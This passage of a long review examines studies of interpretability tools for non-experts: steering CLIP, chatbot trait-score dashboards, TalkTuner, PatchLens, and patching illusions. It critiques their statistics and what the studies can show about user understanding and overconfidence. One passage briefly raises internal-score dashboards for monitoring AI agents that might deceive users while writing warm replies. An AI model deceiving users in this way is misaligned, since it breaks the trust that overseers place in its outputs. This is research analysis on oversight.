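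Sometimes the side effects are much larger. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) studied older skin-lesion classifiers that had learned to rely on plasters, pen marks and reflections in the photographs. When they suppressed all three features on every photograph, accuracy on clean photographs fell from 83.3 to 61.0 per cent in one model and from 85.3 to 51.5 per cent in another. The directions for the unwanted features overlapped with directions the models needed. They give the example of a horse classifier that relies on the striped poles of hurdles. Suppressing the hurdles may also suppress stripes, which the model needs to tell a horse from a zebra.

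Bareeva and colleagues avoided most of the damage by making the correction only on photographs where an unwanted feature seemed to be present and the model had given an answer associated with it. Accuracy returned to 83.0 and 84.4 per cent. Side effects therefore don't rule out steering, but avoiding them took knowledge of when to intervene, which nobody gets from one successful slider movement. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) also reports that steering CLIP can make its answers worse on images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, which a user looking at a well-behaved example has no reason to expect.

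The gender task has the same problem. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP classified both male and female legal secretaries accurately, but was considerably more accurate for male lawyers than for female ones. A participant who switched off the "woman" component and changed a classification from nurse to doctor learned something about that photograph, but not which other jobs had the same error. Switching it off might even cause errors on other images, for example if CLIP also used that component to tell a bride from a groom. A component's label, such as "woman", can also be a poor guide to what steering it will do.

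Researchers could have tested whether the eight engineers had learned anything about CLIP's model boundary by asking them to predict its answers for new photographs, with and without the suspect component, before seeing the results. The *SCAM* collection would have supplied more than a thousand further photographs to choose from.

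## Showing chatbot users the model's internal trait scores: two trials with different results

The interviews with engineers who steered CLIP had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether access to a model's internals changed anyone's confidence. Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn, of the MIT Media Lab, have run two randomised trials that come closer to testing this. They recruited members of the public and showed some of them scores, computed from a chatbot's activations, for traits such as empathy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Participants in one trial could also rewrite the chatbot's instructions, but nobody in either trial could edit its activations. The trials therefore test the effect of seeing information about a model's internals, but not the effect of changing them.

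In the companion trial, which appeared in November 2025, people who saw the scores ended up with more trust in their chatbot than people who didn't see them. In the conversation trial, from May 2026, people who saw scores rated the chatbot more accurately than those who didn't, and only those without scores became more confident that they could predict it. An overseer would much prefer the second result, but the evidence for both is weaker than it first appears.

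### From activations to a trait score

The method averages the activations that go with each of two opposite behaviours, then subtracts one average from the other. For the companion trial in *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had one of Anthropic's Claude models write, for each trait, five pairs of system prompts, which are the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. For empathy, one prompt in a pair contained instructions to be compassionate and the other contained instructions to be detached. Claude also wrote 40 situations to respond to, such as a close friend losing a job.

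Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, then answered every situation under every prompt, which made 400 replies per trait. An OpenAI model rated how strongly each reply expressed the trait, and the researchers threw out replies that didn't match their prompt. At a chosen layer, they averaged the activations over the remaining replies of each kind and took the difference:

*v* = (average for empathetic replies) − (average for unempathetic replies)

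The score says how far a new activation *a* lies in that direction:

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. Suppose activations were lists of only two numbers, and empathetic replies averaged (1, 2) and unempathetic ones (−5, 2). The difference is (6, 0), so only the first number affects the score. The empathetic average scores 1, and the unempathetic average scores −5.

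Raw scores for different traits come out on different scales, so the researchers divided each by the most extreme score they could get from prompts written to push that trait as far as possible. This put every trait on a scale from −1 to 1. Users saw the scores on a wheel with a wedge for each trait, where a longer wedge meant a stronger score.

The researchers checked the scores using prompts that Claude had written to express each trait at five levels. For empathy, toxicity and three other traits, the intended level accounted for between 73 and 90 per cent of the variation in the score. For sycophancy it accounted for a little over half. The score for hallucination (making things up), which a worried user might most want to consult, was the least reliable on the wheel, at only 34 per cent. Shorter prompts also produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

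The conversation trial used better scores. *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) switched to a larger Llama model, cut the list to six traits and collected five times as many replies for toxicity and sycophancy. It also divided by the length of *a* as well as the length of *v*, so that a score doesn't grow just because the activation is large. The intended level now accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in scores for each of the six traits.

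Both checks compare the score with the level of a trait that a prompt was meant to produce, not with how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbot's replies were in a real conversation.

### Eighty people design a companion

In the companion trial, 80 Americans each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. They predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out each trait and said how well they could foresee unintended behaviour. Then 42 of them saw the wheel, while the other 38 saw only a list of the traits and their definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the companion and could rewrite the prompt, which gave the first group a new wheel.

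In the best-known finding, participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits. The researchers could not analyse a sixteenth, "toxic", because no prompt produced a positive score for it. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, Pataranutaporn describes this as a blind spot in how people design personalised AI.

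There may be such a blind spot, but "misjudged" here means that the average prediction differed from the average score, not that the typical person got eleven traits wrong. The two averages are also hard to compare. Someone who expects a very empathetic chatbot might choose 9 out of 10, which the researchers convert to a number on the tool's scale. But the top of that scale is the score that the most extreme artificial prompts produced, and participants couldn't have known that. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may have made predictions look more extreme than they were.

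People did much better at telling which prompts would score higher. Their predictions were positively correlated with the scores for all fifteen traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, so they had some idea of how prompts affect chatbots. The result looks more like people using a different scale than people being wrong about their chatbots.

Participants made these predictions before anyone saw the wheel, and they didn't make them again afterwards. The trial therefore can't show whether the wheel improved anyone's predictions. It can show whether the wheel changed what people did and how they felt, and mostly it didn't:

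| | No display (38) | Display (42) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Reached the character they wanted (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
| Trust in the chatbot after the chat (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |

The finished chatbots had similar scores in both groups, so people who could see a high sycophancy score didn't end up with less sycophantic companions. They were also no more confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour. Yet they rated the wheel's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

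The researchers hoped people would tinker by changing a prompt, watching the wheel change, and learning how one affected the other. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 prompts each, so many can't have done this even once. One who did found that a new prompt "completely changed the character more than I anticipated", the kind of surprise people should learn from. Most people seem to have looked at the wheel, liked it and started chatting.

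### Did the display raise trust?

The conference proceedings version of *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) still reports that the display "significantly increased user trust". That would be worrying if true, because the display didn't help people design a better chatbot or feel surer of predicting what it would do, so their added trust would have had no good basis.

But the evidence that the wheel increased trust is weak. Participants had also rated their trust before the chat, when neither group had seen the wheel. The group that would later see it was already slightly more trusting, though the difference could easily be chance (*p* = .193). The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .437). Comparing only final ratings is legitimate in a randomised trial, but when the groups start at different levels, the change is a better measure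 of the display's effect.

The trust result was also the only significant one among seven comparisons of post-chat ratings or changes in ratings. If the display had no effect and the seven comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant about 30 per cent of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because several of the comparisons use the same answers. Still, a *p*-value of .042 with 80 people is weak evidence.

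Karny and colleagues suggest that the wheel built trust by letting people see how their instructions affected the model, without making them overconfident. Confidence did not rise, which is consistent with that suggestion but equally consistent with the wheel having no effect on either.

### Watching the scores change during a chat

The conversation trial had 246 participants and a stronger design. In each of two sessions, participants read a system prompt, rated the chatbot on six traits from −10 to +10, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. One prompt set up an obedient, formal assistant and the other a bold character willing to play any role. The order varied between participants.

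Nobody saw scores in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed wheel of trait scores based on the system prompt alone, and 80 saw a wheel that changed after every turn. The changing wheel came with a chart of how each trait had moved, and it flagged the trait that had just shifted most. All three groups did everything twice, so practice can't explain a difference between them in the second session.

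The researchers converted the ratings to the range −1 to 1 and measured each person's error across the six traits:

error = √( [(*r*₁ − *s*₁)² + … + (*r*₆ − *s*₆)²] / 6 )

Here *r* is the person's rating of a trait and *s* is the internal score. Karny and colleagues call this "calibration error", but it measures accuracy rather than calibration, because participants didn't say how sure they were of each rating.

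In the first session, the average error was between 0.6 and 0.7 on most measures. Chatting raised the error against the chatbot's starting scores from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. Some of that increase might be because the chatbot's behaviour changed during the conversation, but the error was no lower when measured against the scores from the end of the conversation.

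In the second session, both kinds of wheel together reduced the error on all four measures. The effects are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less error:

| When people rated the chatbot | Scores the researchers compared this with | Effect of a display |
|---|---|---|
| Before chatting | at the start | −0.49 |
| After chatting | at the start | −0.34 |
| After chatting | at the end | −0.35 |
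| After chatting | averaged over the conversation | −0.36 |

The last row is the most natural measure, since the researchers asked people to judge the whole conversation. An effect of −0.36 means the average person with a wheel had less error than about 64 per cent of those without one. On this measure, the changing wheel reduced error by a further 0.32 standard deviations compared with the fixed one. The benefit came mostly in conversations with the role-player, whose scores shifted more.

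If the error measured how well people understood the chatbot, that result would encourage anyone who wants to give overseers access to model internals.

### Grading people against the tool's own readings

The researchers used the internal scores shown on the wheel as the right answers. This is a problem because only the people who saw the wheel had seen those answers, or something close to them.

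If the empathy score were pure noise, unconnected with anything the chatbot wrote, people who saw it would still match it better than people who had to judge from the conversation. The trial would still find that the display reduced error. So the reduction shows that people report a score more accurately when they can see it, but it can't show that the display helped anyone understand the chatbot's behaviour.

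One participant, P224, read supportive replies and rated the chatbot as empathetic. The internal scores didn't match, and the trial recorded P224 as badly wrong. Most people would say that a chatbot that writes supportive replies is empathetic, at least in the sense that matters to the person reading them. If the score doesn't reflect that, the error is more likely in the score than in P224's rating.

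The scores do carry information, since they closely follow the level of a trait requested in a system prompt. An overseer may also want internal scores most when the chatbot's words can't be relied on, and the revised paper proposes dashboards of this kind for watching AI agents that might deceive people. A chatbot could write warm sentences while its activations leaned towards coldness, and its replies might turn cold twenty turns later. But the trial doesn't show that the score predicts later replies. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether the chatbot has fooled a user or the tool has marked the user wrongly.

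Karny and colleagues reply that people couldn't just copy the answers, because they had to integrate the scores over a whole conversation. This is a fair answer to the charge of copying, at least for ratings made after the chat, since people with the changing wheel saw new scores every turn and had to form an overall impression of them. But it doesn't answer the objection about noise. If the scores are unreliable measures of the trait, combining them in one's head is harder than copying one, but the extra effort doesn't make the rating more accurate.

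The reply also doesn't cover the ratings people made before chatting. During those ratings, the wheel was next to the rating form and showed the same scores the researchers used to measure error. This comparison produced the largest effect in the trial, −0.49. People in the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues may also have been able to look up answers, but those answers were at least facts about what the algorithm would decide.

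### Right size, wrong direction

The researchers also measured how often people correctly judged the direction of a trait, such as whether the chatbot was more toxic or more respectful. In the first session, people judged the direction correctly about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In the second, the wheel made no significant difference to their accuracy (*p* = .67).

So people with a wheel gave ratings closer to the scores but were no better at telling whether a score was positive or negative. This can happen if the wheel teaches people how large the scores usually are. Suppose someone would have rated a trait at 0.8 but, after seeing mostly short wedges, rates it at 0.4. If the internal score is 0.2, the error falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If the score is −0.2, the error falls by the same amount, from 1.0 to 0.6, even though the person still has the direction wrong.

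Giving every trait a zero might have beaten the average participant in the first session. The error would have been below 0.6 unless the scores were typically more than 0.6 away from zero. If people can do well on a measure without expressing an opinion, it is a poor test of what they know about a chatbot.

It is also odd that people who had just chatted with a bot for ten minutes couldn't say whether it was toxic or respectful. Perhaps they really were that bad at it. But the scores may have had their zero in the wrong place. In the earlier example, empathetic replies averaged a score of 1 and unempathetic ones −5, so the halfway point was −2, not 0. A mildly warm reply with a score of −1 would be closer to the empathetic average, but the wheel would show it as unempathetic, which is roughly what happened to P224. In general, zero falls halfway between the two averages only if both are lists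 of the same length in the geometric sense:

‖average for empathetic replies‖ = ‖average for unempathetic replies‖

The researchers' rescaling stretches the positive and negative scores separately and leaves zero where it was, so it wouldn't correct a misplaced zero point. The check against intended levels wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a score can rise perfectly in step with a trait and still cross zero at the wrong point. It is only a guess that this happened in the trial, but it would produce success rates close to chance.

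The instructions may have added to the confusion. After the chat, people had to "rate the activation level" of each trait on a form. Those who had spent ten minutes with a wheel might have known what that meant, but those who had only seen a list of definitions would naturally have rated the chatbot's behaviour and lost marks, because the researchers were scoring something else.

In the revised text, people also checked whether the artificial system prompts expressed the traits at the intended levels. This supports the claim that the scores track what a prompt asks for, but the check did not cover the chatbot's replies, which users read and P224 was judging. In a simulation in the paper, Claude wrote messages designed to draw out particular traits in the assistant. The messages meant to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while those meant to draw out sycophancy raised the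 sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the assistant resisted the flattery or the score did not reflect its sycophancy, and someone would have to read the replies to find out which.

The obvious fix is to have independent judges rate the replies and to score participants against those ratings. If people shown a wheel came closer to the judges' ratings too, the trial would be good evidence that seeing a model's internals helps people understand it.

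### Confidence with and without the scores

The most direct evidence on overconfidence comes from participants' ratings of their ability to predict the chatbot's behaviour, given on a seven-point scale before the first session and after the second. In the group that never saw a wheel, these ratings rose by 0.41 points (*p* = .046), and trust rose by 0.27 (*p* = .014). The groups with a wheel showed no such increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing the scores reduced overconfidence, and Pataranutaporn told MIT Media Lab that people who see them are less likely to become overconfident.

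To support that, the rise in one group would have to be significantly larger than the change in the others. The paper doesn't report this comparison. It reports that one group's rise was statistically significant and the others' weren't, which can happen even when the groups barely differ. If one group rises by 0.41 and another by 0.25, the first rise may be significant and the second not, although the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

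A rise of 0.41 among 81 people, with a *p*-value of .046, implies a standard error of about 0.20. If ratings varied as much among the 165 people with a wheel, the difference between the two groups' changes would have a standard error of about 0.25, and would need to be about 0.5 points to be significant. Ratings among the people with a wheel would therefore have had to fall by nearly 0.1 points. They may have done so, but "no such increase" doesn't establish it.

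The companion trial did compare the changes directly and found no significant difference in how much people's confidence changed. For unintended behaviour in general, confidence rose slightly more among people who saw the wheel (*p* = .159), the opposite of what happened in the conversation trial. The trials also had opposite results on trust, which ended higher with a wheel in the first trial but rose only without one in the second.

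The trials differ in ways that could explain their different results. In one, people judged a chatbot they had designed themselves and may have been proud of, while in the other they judged two that the researchers had set up. People in the companion trial also saw the wheel after making their predictions, so they weren't about to give a rating when they saw it. But with results this close to the threshold, chance is as good an explanation as any of these differences.

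If the pattern from the conversation trial holds up, it may have more to do with feedback than with activations. People with a wheel got a kind of feedback, because they could see when their impression of the chatbot disagreed with the readings. Those without one did the same exercise twice, never learned how they had done, and became more confident. The crowd workers in the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues also became much less confident once they saw their marks.

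However, such feedback helps only if it is right. Someone like P224, who had correctly noticed that the replies were supportive, might see "unempathetic" on the wheel and decide that they were bad at reading chatbots. Their confidence would fall, which would count as a success in the trial. An overseer who learned to distrust a sound judgement this way would be worse off than one who had never seen the wheel.

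### Changing the model's picture of the user

Neither trial let people change the model's internal state, but the TalkTuner dashboard does. Its designers found that they could extract information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of an openly available language model. The dashboard shows these inferences next to the conversation and updates them as the user chats. Users can also set them by hand, for example to make the model treat them as older or better educated, and see how the answers change.

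This is much closer to tinkering, because the user changes one thing inside the model, asks the same question again and compares the two answers. In the designers' study, people who chatted with the system said they appreciated seeing the internal states, which helped them expose biased behaviour, and felt more in control.

Those findings cover what people noticed and how they felt, not how well they could predict the model's treatment of a different user or question, so they can't show whether people's confidence exceeded their knowledge. People could feel more in control whether or not their confidence was justified. The control was real, because the setting changed the answers, whereas choosing a lottery ticket doesn't change the odds of winning. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people thought better of a statistical model merely because they could adjust its estimates, and TalkTuner's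 users may have been pleased for the same reason.

Helping users expose bias is a more solid result than making them feel in control. A user who changes "female" to "male" and gets a different answer to the same question has learned something they couldn't have learned from the original answer alone, unless the answer would have changed anyway on a second try. They still don't know which other questions the model answers differently for men and women, and the dashboard doesn't give them much reason to check.

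## Letting beginners patch a language model: the PatchLens study

PatchLens lets complete beginners change a language model's activations with a mouse, whereas people in the trials of trait scores could only see a summary of a chatbot's activations. Lincroft and colleagues tested PatchLens in a trial with 61 people, measuring both what they knew about language models afterwards and how well they thought they could explain it. PatchLens users scored somewhat lower than people who used an older teaching tool, but rated themselves slightly higher. We would expect this if tinkering makes people overconfident, but there are several other possible explanations.

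### Dragging "Paris" into the Colosseum

PatchLens displays the logit lens's grid of words, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Clicking a cell opens a longer ranked list.

In the paper's example, a learner enters the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The learner then drags the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 onto the cell for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", at the same layer. PatchLens reruns the Colosseum prompt with the copied activation and shows the result in a third grid, which ends in "Paris".

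The copied activation was sufficient to produce "Paris", in the terms of *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). To test whether it is also necessary, the learner would have to patch in the opposite direction, copying the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower prompt to see whether "Paris" disappears.

The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, copying in one is enough to produce "Paris", but disrupting one leaves the answer intact because the other still works. If the model needs both, disrupting either breaks the answer, but copying in only one does nothing. So a learner whose patch leaves "Rome" unchanged can't conclude that the activation is irrelevant. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls what a successful patch identifies a "control handle", which may be one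 of several.

The patch also doesn't show that layer 20 computed the Eiffel Tower's location. The copied activation carries the results of all the earlier layers, and any of them could have computed it. Patching also can only reveal parts of the model whose activations differ between the two prompts. The parts that detect that the sentence calls for a city do the same thing in both runs, so copying their activations would change nothing, however important those parts are.

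The words in the cells can also mislead learners. The cell for "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third. The patch moves the entire list of numbers, and the words are only an approximate reading of that list. Something in it turned "Rome" into "Paris", but it needn't be the part that the lens translated as "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the patch establishes that the output depended on the information a learner read in the cell.

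Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time also can't generally show whether an effect would survive a change elsewhere in the model. Testing this requires changing an earlier component and measuring the later one's effect again. They did this for two connected groups of attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. The effect largely survived in that case, but a beginner who has run only one patch can't know whether theirs would.

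Nor does moving "Paris" into the Colosseum prompt show an overseer which landmarks the model puts in the wrong city.

### Thirteen philosophy students

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a programming notebook on the logit lens and then explored questions of their own. They read activations but didn't change any.

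One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in a model's middle layers. The student's prompt paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then left "pilot" for the model to pair. "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was sensibly unsure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior" from this result, even though it looks like a stereotype that didn't show in the final answer.

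Most of the students said they now understood more about how language models produce text. Some became more confident in explaining the process, but others, who had been the most confident beforehand, became less confident. One of them, with a computer science background, reported understanding "a lot less about how LLMs work".

Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as recalibration rather than loss, because the same students were making competent observations. They may be right, since many of the students were surprised to learn that a model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, and someone who had felt sure they knew how chatbots work would have good reason to reconsider.

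But recalibration means that confidence moved closer to accuracy, and nobody measured accuracy. A student's good observation about one prompt doesn't show whether their initial confidence was justified. The most confident students also had the most room to fall. With thirteen people whose ratings partly reflect chance, regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The recalibration account also doesn't cover the students whose confidence rose, who may or may not have had good reason for it.

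The setting may have mattered too. Several students declined to give an opinion on the techniques, or said their trust in the logit lens came from talking to the people running the workshop. Someone using a tool alone wouldn't have that help.

### The tool they compared it with

For the trial, Lincroft and colleagues needed another interactive tool that beginners could use. They chose *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which runs the smallest GPT-2 in a web browser and draws the flow of information through it. Users can type their own text and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next word, but they can't edit activations. More than 563,000 people have used it, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*.

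In an earlier trial, Cho and colleagues randomly assigned beginners to the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video, then gave them a closed-book quiz of seven questions. The final analysis included 90 people, 30 in each group. The tool's users got 73.3 per cent of the answers right, significantly more than either other group. People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored no better than those who read the blog post.

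Cho and colleagues suggest that the video gave people an "illusory understanding", while users learned what they did and didn't know by experimenting with the tool. This counts against the idea that interaction is especially likely to make people overconfident, and is consistent with the finding that watching a juggler twenty times made people think they had learned to juggle.

The evidence is still only suggestive, because the researchers compared group averages and didn't check whether individuals knew which questions they had got right. The tool's users were more accurate than the video group, but they were also more confident that they could explain the basics. The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, mostly to ensure that everyone in the analysis had studied the material, and overseers with a deadline may be less diligent than those who remained.

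### Sixty-one beginners

Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI, and randomly assigned them to a guided PatchLens tutorial or Transformer Explainer. Afterwards everyone answered thirteen multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. Then, without having seen their scores, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they could explain each of the nine topics covered.

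| | PatchLens (32) | Transformer Explainer (29) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Share of answers correct | 57% | 67% | |
| Self-rated ability to explain (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 | 0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |
| Self-rating minus accuracy (percentage points) | +4.8 | −10.5 | |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 | |

To compare ratings with accuracy, the researchers converted each rating *x* to a percentage:

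100 × (*x* − 1) / 4

The study converted participants' self-ratings to a percentage scale, with 1 as zero, 3 as 50 and 5 as 100, then averaged the gaps between rating and accuracy across topics. PatchLens users overrated themselves a little, and Transformer Explainer users underrated themselves by about twice as much.

### Why this looks like overconfidence

PatchLens users found the work less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users did and felt at least as able to explain the material, but showed no sign of having learned more. Of the four measures of user experience, only mental demand differed significantly (*p* = .009). Research on processing fluency suggests that people take ease as a sign of knowledge, which would produce this pattern. PatchLens users' self-ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one for Transformer Explainer users. Lincroft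 and colleagues compare this to the overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues found in data scientists.

Before and after using their tool, people also rated how far they agreed that they could explain why a language model produced one response rather than another. This question came closer to what an overseer might claim, and a few patches would be poor grounds for such a claim. Agreement rose for more people in the PatchLens group than in the other group, but the difference could easily be chance.

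The tutorial may also have encouraged confidence. Lincroft and colleagues tested every prompt in it beforehand, so that a learner's first attempt at each technique would clearly work. This is sensible teaching, because a beginner can't tell an informative failure from a broken tool. In an earlier pilot, two students lost confidence in PatchLens after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading results. But with pretested prompts, learners saw the techniques succeed more often than they would have with their own.

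Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people using Transformer Explainer, but their prompts often followed the tutorial's patterns. Twelve people tried factual sentences like the landmark examples, such as "the capital of australia is". Like the students who tested 8, 10, 12 in Wason's number puzzle, they were mostly trying cases that resembled ones they had already seen work.

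### Why it may be something else

The results are too uncertain to show that PatchLens users knew less. The interval for the knowledge gap runs from a deficit of nearly three questions to a small advantage, and the trial could reliably detect only a gap of 2.2 questions or more. When the researchers added back six people they had excluded, mostly for gaming the screening questions, the gap shrank to 0.54 questions.

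The evidence for the mismatch between ratings and scores is slightly stronger than the evidence for either result alone. Relative to their share of correct answers, PatchLens users gave ratings about 13 points higher than Transformer Explainer users did. A rough calculation from the published figures, allowing for the correlation between ratings and scores, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 26 points. The researchers treated the mismatch as descriptive and didn't test it. Because the interval nearly includes zero, the trial should be repeated before the mismatch is accepted as real.

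Even if the mismatch is real, it doesn't show which group was badly calibrated. The conversion treats a rating of 1 as expecting to get nothing right, but each question had four options, so guessing alone would get about a quarter right. If a rating of 1 becomes 25 per cent instead of zero, the average ratings become 71 per cent for PatchLens and 68 for Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users then overrate themselves by 14 points, and Transformer Explainer users are almost perfectly calibrated. The difference between the groups hardly changes, but whether anyone was overconfident, and by how much, depends on an arbitrary choice about what score a rating of 1 represents.

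Transformer Explainer may have caused the difference by making its users too modest. Its tutorial introduces terms such as "embeddings" and "attention heads", and nearly half of its users complained of unfamiliar terms or missing background, compared with about a tenth of PatchLens users. The Harvard physics students learned more in the class that felt harder, but underrated what they had learned. The trial had no group that used neither tool, so the results can't show whether PatchLens raised people's confidence too far or Transformer Explainer lowered it.

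The groups may also have known different amounts at the start. Nobody took the knowledge test before using a tool, and the Transformer Explainer group happened to be more interested in learning about AI, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Adjusting for this and one other imbalance left the knowledge gap almost unchanged, at 1.28 questions. That is mildly reassuring, but interest in a subject is only a loose guide to knowledge of it.

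The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of patching. Both tools are interactive, and they differ in the model they run, the words they use and what they teach. The results count prompts rather than patches, so it isn't clear how much patching people did. One user spent a long time on the drag-and-drop patch and reported, "I don't think I got it to work".

The researchers also tested resolution, which is whether people did better on the topics they felt surer about. An overseer needs this as well as calibration. PatchLens users seemed to do better on those topics and Transformer Explainer users didn't, which is a hint in PatchLens's favour, though either result could be chance. Fifteen of the 61 people gave all nine topics the same rating, so their ratings had no resolution.

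### What the thirteen questions measured

Lincroft and colleagues think the knowledge result was inconclusive partly because of the test itself. PatchLens teaches beginners very little of the field's vocabulary and instead lets them watch predictions form. One test question was about what changes inside a model when a user includes examples in a prompt. Three of the four answers, including the right one, referred to the model's "weights", a word the PatchLens tutorial never uses, so a learner who understood the idea could still have been confused by the question.

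That complaint is fair, but dropping the question narrows the gap by only about a quarter, from 1.22 to 0.91. The researchers also mention the groups' different starting points and the uneven exclusions as possible causes of the gap.

A second question, which may have been harder for PatchLens users for a different reason, asked what a model had done when it answered a question correctly without looking anything up. The right answer was that the model had generated the reply from patterns in its training, and one wrong answer was that it had applied stored facts and rules. Someone who has just dragged "Paris" from one prompt to another could easily think of "Paris" as a stored fact. Researchers use similar language, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching as a way to find the parts of a model responsible for "factual recall".

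This topic and two others together accounted for nearly two thirds of the gap between the groups. The explanation is a guess, because the results don't show which wrong answers people chose. If it is right, either the question was unfair or patching gave people a misleading picture of how models answer questions. The second possibility would be a more interesting failure than forgetting a definition.

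The bigger problem for oversight is that all thirteen questions are about language models in general, such as why a chatbot might cite a court case that doesn't exist. None is about what Llama would do with a new prompt, so someone could get all thirteen right without knowing where that model's boundary lies. The trial therefore tests whether people overrate their textbook knowledge. People who do may or may not also overrate their ability to predict a particular model.

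### When scores fell even without a lesson

In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), Zhao, Michal and colleagues had earlier reported what looks like a stronger case of confidence rising without knowledge. They gave 605 people an interactive lesson about AI, a static version of the same lesson, or no lesson. The study covered four topics, with about 50 people in each group for each topic. In the interactive lesson on language models, people could blank out a word in a sentence, see the model's guesses, and watch the guesses change as they edited the rest of the sentence.

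Test scores on that topic fell in all three groups, but people's ratings of their own AI literacy rose. On a five-point scale, the ratings rose by 0.21 points after the interactive lesson, 0.15 after the static one, and 0.08 with no lesson, though the last increase could be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive than topics such as fairness. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the lesson may have shown learners the wrong thing, and that seeing a model's internal states might help. Neither explanation accounts for why scores also fell among people who had no lesson, but that drop wasn't statistically significant and may have been due to chance.

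A simpler possibility is that the second test was harder. People answered different questions before and after. In the interactive group, the first questions were about a model that summarises scientific papers, and the later ones were about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a legal brief. If the legal questions were harder, scores could have fallen even if people had learned something.

Comparing the groups after the lesson avoids this problem. People who had the interactive lesson on language models scored 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the static lesson and 63 per cent for no lesson. Across all four topics, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the interactive and static lessons in test scores or self-ratings, so there is little sign that interaction made people overconfident. The self-ratings were also a poor measure of felt understanding, because many of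 the statements were about using AI, such as being able to make everyday life easier with it. Someone could reasonably agree more strongly with such a statement after a lesson without believing they understood language models any better.

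## When the intervention misleads the expert: false results from patching and steering

A patch can mislead experts as well as beginners who haven't been taught the method's limits. It can change the output as predicted across many sentences and still point to a part of the model that plays no role in producing the answer. Such a result is an interpretability illusion, because it appears to reveal how the model works but doesn't reflect the mechanism the model uses. Studies of these illusions test the methods, so they can show that trusting a result would be a mistake, but they don't measure how many researchers trusted it or how sure they were.

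### A patch that works for the wrong reason

PatchLens copies a whole activation from one run to another. Researchers often copy only part of one, because they want to know which direction in it carries a particular piece of information. They take a direction *v* of length 1, measure how far each run's activation lies along it, and shift one activation until it matches the other in that direction:

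*h*(patched) = *h* + (*h*′ · *v* − *h* · *v*) *v*

Here *h* is the activation in the run that the patch changes, and *h*′ is the activation it copies from. The part of *h* at right angles to *v* stays the same.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how patching can mislead. The network multiplies one number, *x*, by (1, 0, 1) to get three internal numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*). It then multiplies those by (0, 2, 1) and adds the results, which gives *x* again. Only the third internal number carries *x* to the output. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, because the network multiplies it by zero. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

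Suppose someone runs the network on 1 and patches in the value along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the run on 5. This direction mixes the first two numbers and leaves out the third.

- Running on 1 gives *h* = (1, 0, 1), and the output is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.
- Running on 5 gives *h*′ = (5, 0, 5), and the output is 0 × 5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5.
- The two activations lie at 1/√2 and 5/√2 along *v*, a difference of 4/√2.
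- The shift is 4/√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0).
- The patched activation is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
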